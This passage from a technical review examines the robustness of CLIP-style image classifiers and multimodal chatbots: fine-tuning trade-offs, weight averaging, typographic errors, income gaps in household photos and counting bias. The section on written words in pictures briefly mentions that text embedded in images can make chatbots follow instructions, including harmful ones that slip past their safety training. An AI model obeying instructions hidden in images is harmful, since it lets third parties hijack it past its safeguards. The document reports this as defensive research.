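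Because the image encoder stayed frozen, the probe could change only how much each feature counted towards each class. The new weights suited the pictures in ImageNet and ImageNetV2, whose creators copied ImageNet's collection process, but not drawings or staged photographs. This suggests that much of what a classifier learns from ImageNet's labels is specific to how the organisers chose and labelled the pictures.

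The trend line for ordinary ImageNet networks gives the size of the loss. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted it as

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{V2}}) = 0.923\cdot\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}) - 0.490.$$

The accuracy trend for standard ImageNet models predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2 for zero-shot CLIP and 75.8% for the linear probe. Their actual accuracies were 70.1% and 75.9%, so CLIP's effective robustness on that set fell from 5.9 points to 0.1.

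The gain may have causes other than spurious correlations. Labelled pictures also show a classifier what each class means, so a probe can learn which of ImageNet's two "crane" classes is the bird. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do but handles ambiguous names much worse. Learning the intended meaning is legitimate, and it would help more on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet-Sketch, whose makers found their pictures by searching for the class names. Texture may matter too. Giving more weight to a dog's coat helps with photographs, where it is good evidence, but hurts with line drawings, which don't show it. Radford and colleagues asked whether the gain came from spurious correlations and wrote that they had no confident answer.

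The loss of robustness grows with the amount of ImageNet data. The same team fitted classifiers to between 1 and 128 labelled pictures per class. At equal ImageNet accuracy, these were less robust than zero-shot CLIP but more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks, though the advantage over ordinary networks shrank as the number of pictures rose. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) describes a similar pattern for Google's BASIC model, which its developers fine-tuned on 1% to 50% of ImageNet's labels. In the worst case, accuracy rose 3% on ImageNet but fell 8.3% on ImageNet-R.

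### Robustness that rises and then fades

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned BiT networks on ImageNet after pretraining on Google's 300 million images, and measured robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 peaked partway through and vanished by the end, while some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

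Accuracy on the shifted sets kept rising in these runs, but too slowly to keep pace with the trend line. CLIP's accuracy fell on four sets, probably because CLIP starts fine-tuning with a working classifier, while a BiT network starts with an untrained output layer.

The researchers also tested a BiT network without fine-tuning it, by matching the classes in its pretraining data to ImageNet's. Its effective robustness equalled CLIP's, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. BiT learned from labels rather than captions, which agrees with the evidence that captions are not what makes CLIP robust.

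Robust models also got some images right that ordinary networks got wrong. Every ordinary network in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images. A BiT network at its peak classified 237 of these correctly, about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and found no pattern.

Limiting how much a network forgot during fine-tuning did not preserve its effective robustness. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to classify the small images of CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Neither keeping the original output layer nor changing the order of easy and hard examples helped.

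### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for this distortion. Fine-tuning usually begins by putting a new output layer with random weights on top of the pretrained network. The early errors come mostly from that layer, but training also changes the features below it to correct them.

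They analysed a simplified network that computes $v\cdot Bx$, where the matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features and $v$ is the output layer. For a training example with the correct answer $y$, one step of training changes $B$ by

$$\Delta B \propto (y - v\cdot Bx)\,v\,x^{\top}.$$

If an input $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, then $x^{\top}u = 0$ and fine-tuning does not change its features $Bu$. Fine-tuning does change the features of familiar inputs, and the output layer adjusts to them, so it no longer fits the features of unfamiliar inputs.

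As an example with invented numbers, suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$ and the pretrained network has one perfect feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$. In every training example, $x_2$ is zero. A linear probe learns the output weight $v=1$, which is right everywhere. Fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $v\,b_1=1$. With very small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. The network now fits the training data exactly, but when only $x_2$ is present its answer is 21% too small. Stopping early would not help, because $v$ only rises from 0 to 0.79 during training.

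If $v$ starts at 1, the error is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. This is why the remedy, LP-FT ("linear probing then fine-tuning"), first fits the output layer with the features frozen and then fine-tunes everything.

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts:

| Method | Average on ordinary tests | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
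| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

With a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the linear probe scored 70.6% on ImageNet-R and full fine-tuning scored 52.4%. On ImageNet-A, the scores were 45.7% and 27.8%. Full fine-tuning scored higher on ImageNetV2, where the shift is small. Even with early stopping based on the shifted test data, which favours fine-tuning, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% against 67.1% for the probe.

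Direct measurements of the features support part of the theory. On one animal dataset, LP-FT moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The theory also predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of familiar images further than those of unfamiliar images, but the measured difference was only about 13%.

The theory favours linear probing over full fine-tuning only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite order on six kinds of picture, including infographics and quick drawings. When models were trained on one kind and tested on the others, linear probing did worst (61%) and full fine-tuning did best (73%).

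Feature distortion also cannot explain the first experiment in this section, because a linear probe leaves the features unchanged and CLIP's probe still lost accuracy on four of the shifted sets. There are therefore at least two problems. The output layer fits ImageNet too closely, and full fine-tuning damages the features as well.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combined the zero-shot and fine-tuned models into one. If $\theta_0$ is the full list of weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ the list afterwards, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

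$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends $\alpha = 0.5$, a plain average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, when nothing is known about future images. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run. The table shows the paper's results for CLIP ViT-L/14, with full fine-tuning started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier rather than a random output layer.

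| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

The averaged model beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all six sets, but it did not keep all of CLIP's effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, zero-shot CLIP scores 5.8 points higher than the trend line above predicts, the averaged model 1.8 points higher, and the fine-tuned model 0.1 points lower.

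Averaging also removes the difficulty of using ImageNet data alone to choose between fine-tuning runs. Two runs of a smaller CLIP model, identical except for a tenfold difference in learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets.

When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights is the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores. If the classifiers disagree, the averaged model tends to give the answer of the one with the larger margin between its top two scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned classifier had the larger margin on ImageNet, while the zero-shot classifier did under distribution shift.

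The success of weight averaging is more surprising with full fine-tuning, because averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a network no better than guessing. But a fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The researchers leave open why models along this line also do so well on shifted data.

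The method also works on models pretrained without captions. On a vision transformer pretrained on Google's 300 million labelled images, it raised accuracy under distribution shift by 2.2 points compared with fine-tuning, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

### Newer methods

Five years on, plain averaging is still close to the best result. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 with a method called SAE-FT. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's outputs as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts such as "ladder". SAE-FT then penalises the use of features that the model did not use for the same image before fine-tuning. A simpler version, the L2 penalty,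 penalises any change in the outputs.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets | Similarity to zero-shot outputs | Dictionary features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 0.40 | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.83 | 43% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 1.00 | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.99 | 78% |

The similarity score is 1 when two sets of outputs match apart from rotation and scaling. Standard fine-tuning changed the outputs most and was the least robust of the fine-tuned models, which fits the distortion theory. But the last three methods were equally robust even though they kept very different shares of the features. The 19% figure for surviving concepts is also doubtful, because the dictionary described the fine-tuned model's outputs so badly that it may have missed concepts that survived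 in another form.

Weight averaging depends on a reasonably good starting model. On camera-trap pictures from new locations, where the zero-shot ViT-B/16 was almost useless, Morelli and colleagues report that WiSE-FT scored lower than standard fine-tuning (30.8 against 35.6, with all species weighted equally). Wortsman and colleagues had reported a gain from WiSE-FT on the same dataset. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that existing methods do not always preserve the pretrained model's robustness across architectures.

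### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned models on one of eight ImageNet-related test sets, such as ImageNet-A or ImageNet-Sketch, and tested them on the other seven. A ViT-B/16 pretrained only on ImageNet gained 1.3 points on average. The same architecture pretrained on two billion LAION images dropped 38.1 points and ended up below the ImageNet model. LP-FT reduced the drop only to 37.1 points and WiSE-FT to 21.6, while a linear probe dropped only 2.0.

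The training settings caused much of this collapse. With a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the loss shrank from 38.1 to 4.8 points, though the models pretrained on web images were still the least robust of the ViT-B/16 group. In a separate comparison of CLIP ViT-B/32 models, the loss grew with the size of the pretraining set, from 7.3 points with 100 million images to 33.0 with two billion.

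### The trade-off in the largest models

Larger models still show the trade-off. The table shows how accuracy changes, in percentage points, when a linear probe trained on ImageNet replaces the zero-shot classifier. For the two 2025 models, the zero-shot scores come from Bolya and colleagues and the probe scores from Siméoni and colleagues. The two teams used different procedures, so differences of about a point between rows mean little.

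| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | +9.2 | +5.8 | −4.7 | −2.8 | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| ViT-22B (2023) | +3.6 | +2.3 | −1.7 | – | −6.3 | −13.3 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | +4.1 | +1.8 | −4.4 | −5.6 | −5.9 | −9.4 |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | +3.9 | +1.4 | −4.3 | −4.6 | −3.6 | −8.0 |

The newer models gain less than half as much on ImageNet as CLIP did, because their zero-shot accuracy is already about 85%. They lose at least twice as much on ObjectNet as CLIP did. On ImageNetV2, the probe lowers Perception Encoder from 4.4 points above the trend line to 0.3, almost exactly what happened to CLIP four years earlier.

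## Failures that large models still show

The best zero-shot models now name the object in a picture correctly about nine times in ten on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. They still fail on images that these test sets don't cover, including pictures with misleading words in them, household objects from poor homes, medical and satellite images, and familiar objects that someone has altered. Some of these failures come from shortcuts, and others come from a shortage of examples, which more varied data could fix.

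### Written words in the picture

Captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover. A model can match many of these pictures to their captions by reading the words, without recognising the object. In 2021 Goh and colleagues found that a handwritten label on an object made CLIP classify it as whatever the label named, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots.

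*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs that nine people took in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph showed an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The researchers also made two copies of each photograph, one with the writing covered up and one with the word added back in a computer font. Each model chose between two labels, the object and the written word. Guessing would give 50%, so a score below that means the model usually chose the word.

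| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI, 336-pixel images | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION, 2 billion images | 98.5% | 74.7% | 23.8 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION, 2 billion images | 99.4% | 70.9% | 28.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 17.8 |
| LLaVA 7B (chatbot) | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 34B (chatbot) | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
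| Claude Sonnet 4 (chatbot) | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o (chatbot) | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

The 99 CLIP-type models lost an average of 26 points to handwriting and 36 to the computer font. Neither model size nor five times as much training data of the same kind made a noticeable difference. A ViT-B/16 scored 69.0% after training on 400 million LAION images and 69.2% after training on two billion.

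The selection of the training data mattered much more. The same ViT-B/16 design reached 91.8% when its training set kept only images whose captions related to ImageNet classes, and 71.2% when OpenAI's CLIP had picked the images that best matched their captions. A model that can read text in images will probably score pictures with the caption printed in them highly, so training on the images it selects teaches the new model to rely on text too. Some models may also be less affected because they read less well. Among models trained on two billion LAION images, the one with the largest patches, which blur small writing the most, was the least affected.

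This failure closely fits the definition of a shortcut. The models recognised almost every object once the writing was covered, so they did not lack examples of clocks. They relied on the text, a cue that works on web pages but fails when somebody sticks an unrelated word to a clock.

Chatbots are less affected, and size does help them. All the LLaVA chatbots use the OpenAI image encoder from the first row of the table, which scores only 33.9% by itself. The 34B version still reached 84.9%, so the encoder must pass on enough information about the object for a large language model to use. Size does not fully explain the scores, because Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, reached only 71.0%. A chatbot also receives a question about what the picture shows, while a CLIP model only compares the picture with two captions, one of which matches the writing.

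More recent work tries to repair the encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces the problem to a few components of CLIP's vision transformers that mainly carry information about written words. Adjusting those components without retraining made object classification more robust and also helped several chatbots built on such encoders. *QuISE* (2026) describes attacks that go beyond changing a label, in which a chatbot follows instructions written inside an image, including harmful requests that its safety training would have caught as ordinary text.

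### Household objects from poorer homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from homes with a wide range of incomes. In 2025, Bolya and colleagues reported that Perception Encoder was 62.3% accurate on a version with 58 classes. The same model scored 88.2% on ObjectNet, which also shows household objects and has more classes.

Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on Dollar Street. *STAMP* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two accuracies, using 1,600 Dollar Street pictures from households with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841. But the better models gained more points on pictures from richer homes than on those from poorer ones. *STAMP* describes the gains as proportional, and proportional gains widen an existing gap. If accuracy rises by a tenth in both groups, from 60% to 66% and from 40% to 44% (invented numbers),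 the gap grows from 20 points to 22.

*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that zero-shot accuracy on Dollar Street rose with model size, from 50.5% for the smallest version to 55.2% for a larger one, and that the accuracy gap between income levels was slightly smaller than for the first SigLIP. On GeoDE, a set of object photographs from different world regions, the same two versions scored 90.6% and 94.9%. A photograph's geographic origin alone therefore doesn't make an object hard to recognise, though the two sets also differ in their classes.

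Some of the errors on Dollar Street come from the dataset's labels. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes relabelling the collection by what each object is for, correcting wrong labels and giving specific names to items that had been grouped into generic categories. A model that correctly names a regional cooking tool can be marked wrong under the old labels.

The training data also differ widely in how many images they contain from each region. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found this by using captions to estimate the origin of pictures of 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in three large web collections, including the English part of LAION. The estimate is rough because it relies on captions that mention a location, but it supports the view that the gap comes mainly from a shortage of examples. Shortcuts may also contribute, for instance if a model recognises a stove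 partly by the fitted kitchen around it. Testing that would require photographing the same stove in different rooms, as was done with the objects in ObjectNet.

### Medical and satellite images

Camera-trap pictures, satellite images and medical scans are rare on the web compared with everyday photographs. WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts, includes a set of tissue images. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals hardly predicted accuracy on those from a new hospital.

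Starting from a web-trained model doesn't eliminate shortcut learning. In *From What to How*, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's outputs to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, relied on background features, and correcting for them made it more robust. The classifier learned this shortcut from its medical training photographs, where any feature that correlated with the disease helped it predict the labels, so a larger web dataset would not have prevented it.

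Chatbots have a different weakness on specialised images, because they may hardly use them. *SDGBiasBench* (2026) tests chatbots on questions about development indicators, such as those for health and infrastructure, and gives them satellite or street-level pictures and related statistics. Three chatbots with 7 billion parameters relied almost entirely on the statistics and made little use of the pictures. All three are small models from 2023 to 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones.

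*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests stronger chatbots on pairs of images, an original and an edited copy in which the usual answer is wrong.

| Subject | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, edited | Claude Sonnet 4, original | Claude Sonnet 4, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 97.1% | 57.7% | 88.8% | 62.3% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
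| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 77.7% | 67.3% |
| Medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 47.6% | 41.5% |

Both causes seem to contribute to the errors on the medical images. The two models did poorly even on the originals, which suggests a lack of skill or of examples. On the edited copies, 66% of GPT-5's answers and 57% of Claude Sonnet 4's would normally have been right. This doesn't happen everywhere, since GPT-5 was more accurate on the edited industrial images than on the originals. Accuracy dropped by far the most in counting.

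### Counting from memory

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied counting in detail in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They changed one element of familiar things, for example giving a puma a fifth leg, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or removing a piece from the starting position in chess. Their benchmark, VLMBias, has 1,392 images in seven groups, with neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

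All five chatbots in the main test answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered images their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual number or the well-known answer. One of the seven groups, optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, raises that average because the chatbots scored 51% on it, about the same as guessing. Without that group the average is 11%. Accuracy was 2% for animals with an extra leg, although people could count those legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

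Vo and colleagues also tested whether chatbots miscount legs because their image encoders fail to detect the extra one. They took the image encoder from a small chatbot, LLaVA-OneVision, and trained a linear probe on its outputs to separate animals with four legs from animals with five. The probe was right 95.3% of the time. The complete chatbot was right 49.7% of the time, which is about chance, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. They concluded that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

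An image generator drew the four-legged animals and then edited pictures to add the fifth leg, so the probe may have learned to detect traces of editing instead of counting legs, which would itself be a shortcut. Other evidence still supports the researchers' conclusion. Removing the background raised the five chatbots' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, which would be surprising if they had failed only because they could not make out small details.

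Recalling how many legs an animal usually has is the same kind of shortcut as relying on snow to recognise a polar bear. The usual number is nearly always right, but the chatbots give it even when the picture plainly shows a different one.

### Whether newer models count better

In 2025, Vo and colleagues found little benefit from model size. Qwen2.5-VL scored 16.6% with 7 billion parameters and 13.9% with 72 billion, and the larger version gave the usual answer more often (68% against 53%). Training mattered more than size. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters but was trained to point at objects and count them, got 74% of the leg questions right.

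Since then, scores on VLMBias have risen unevenly. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, lists results for several companies' models.

| Chatbot | Accuracy on VLMBias | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | Vo and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.6% | same |
| GPT-5 | 30.7% | same |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | same |
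| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | same |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 58.4% | same |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% | same |

The two sources may have run the test differently, so small differences between their results aren't meaningful. However, the rise from 16% to 51% between two generations of Gemini is too large to dismiss. GPT-5's gain over earlier OpenAI models came largely from chess, where it scored 85%, but it counted the legs correctly on only 5% of the altered animals.

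A high score on a public benchmark can also come from practice on similar pictures. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL trained on simple computer-drawn animals with different numbers of legs. Their accuracy on the altered animals in VLMBias rose from 0% to 35% for one version and to 22% for the other, but they improved much less on other subjects. They had learned to count legs but not to look at the picture before answering. New pictures of many different subjects are therefore a better test of the newer models.

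*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check with 554 pairs of generated pictures of 379 subjects. One picture in each pair is normal, and the other shows an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels or a rabbit with four ears. Most of the numbers are small, because chatbots miscount large groups of objects even when they have no expectation of how many there should be. Each question offers four answers, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

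Sixteen chatbots averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures are majority votes of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes, but even a much lower human score would leave a wide gap. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the chatbots gave the usual number.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the normal pictures (96.9%) but got 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 with 27 billion (62.1%). In most open families, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures, the opposite of what Vo and colleagues had found in older families. The test included only two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and neither is its maker's strongest.

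The main results come from chatbots with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points on average. Warning the models that some pictures had been digitally altered helped by 4.3 points, and so did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models' expectation about the count comes from recognising the parrot in the picture rather than reading its name.

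Whether parts were missing or extra mattered more than any of these remedies. The chatbots gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when a part was missing, as with a three-legged animal, compared with 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. Missing parts are also more likely than extra ones outside a laboratory, since some dogs have three legs and damaged objects are common.

### Misleading cues in ordinary photographs

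Altered pumas and rabbits show a shortcut under extreme conditions. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in questions that chatbots already face in standard tests:

1. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911.
2. GPT-4o suggested which errors might come from a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194 of the 1,717 suggestions.
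3. An image generator made ten new pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it for each question.
4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three chatbots was 30 or more points less accurate with the cue present.

The remaining 124 cues can mislead a chatbot. For example, an umbrella can lead it to answer that the weather is rainy in a sunny picture, and ski poles can lead it to answer that a person on foot is skiing. About a third of the cues involve objects that often appear together, and slightly more involve a visually dominant object that draws the answer away from the one in question.

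On the original 124 questions, all 15 chatbots did worse than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. This is partly because the questions were selected from GPT-4o's mistakes, just as ImageNet-A was selected from ResNet-50's, so the new pictures are a fairer test.

| Chatbot | Original questions | New pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
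| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |

The new pictures went through a filter too. With ten pictures in each group, a 30-point difference occurs by chance about one time in ten, and each question had three chances to pass the filter. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and o3 played no part in the filtering and still scored between 37% and 52%, so most of the cues must have a real effect. It is harder to tell how much they lower accuracy, because the ordinary questions are different and may be easier.

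Prompting GPT-4o to start by identifying possibly misleading features raised its accuracy on the new pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about two points. Retraining worked better. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on pictures containing some of the cues and tested it on questions with other cues. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so the model had learned something more general than a list of cues to ignore. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, because cues such as umbrellas are usually reliable signs of rain in those questions.
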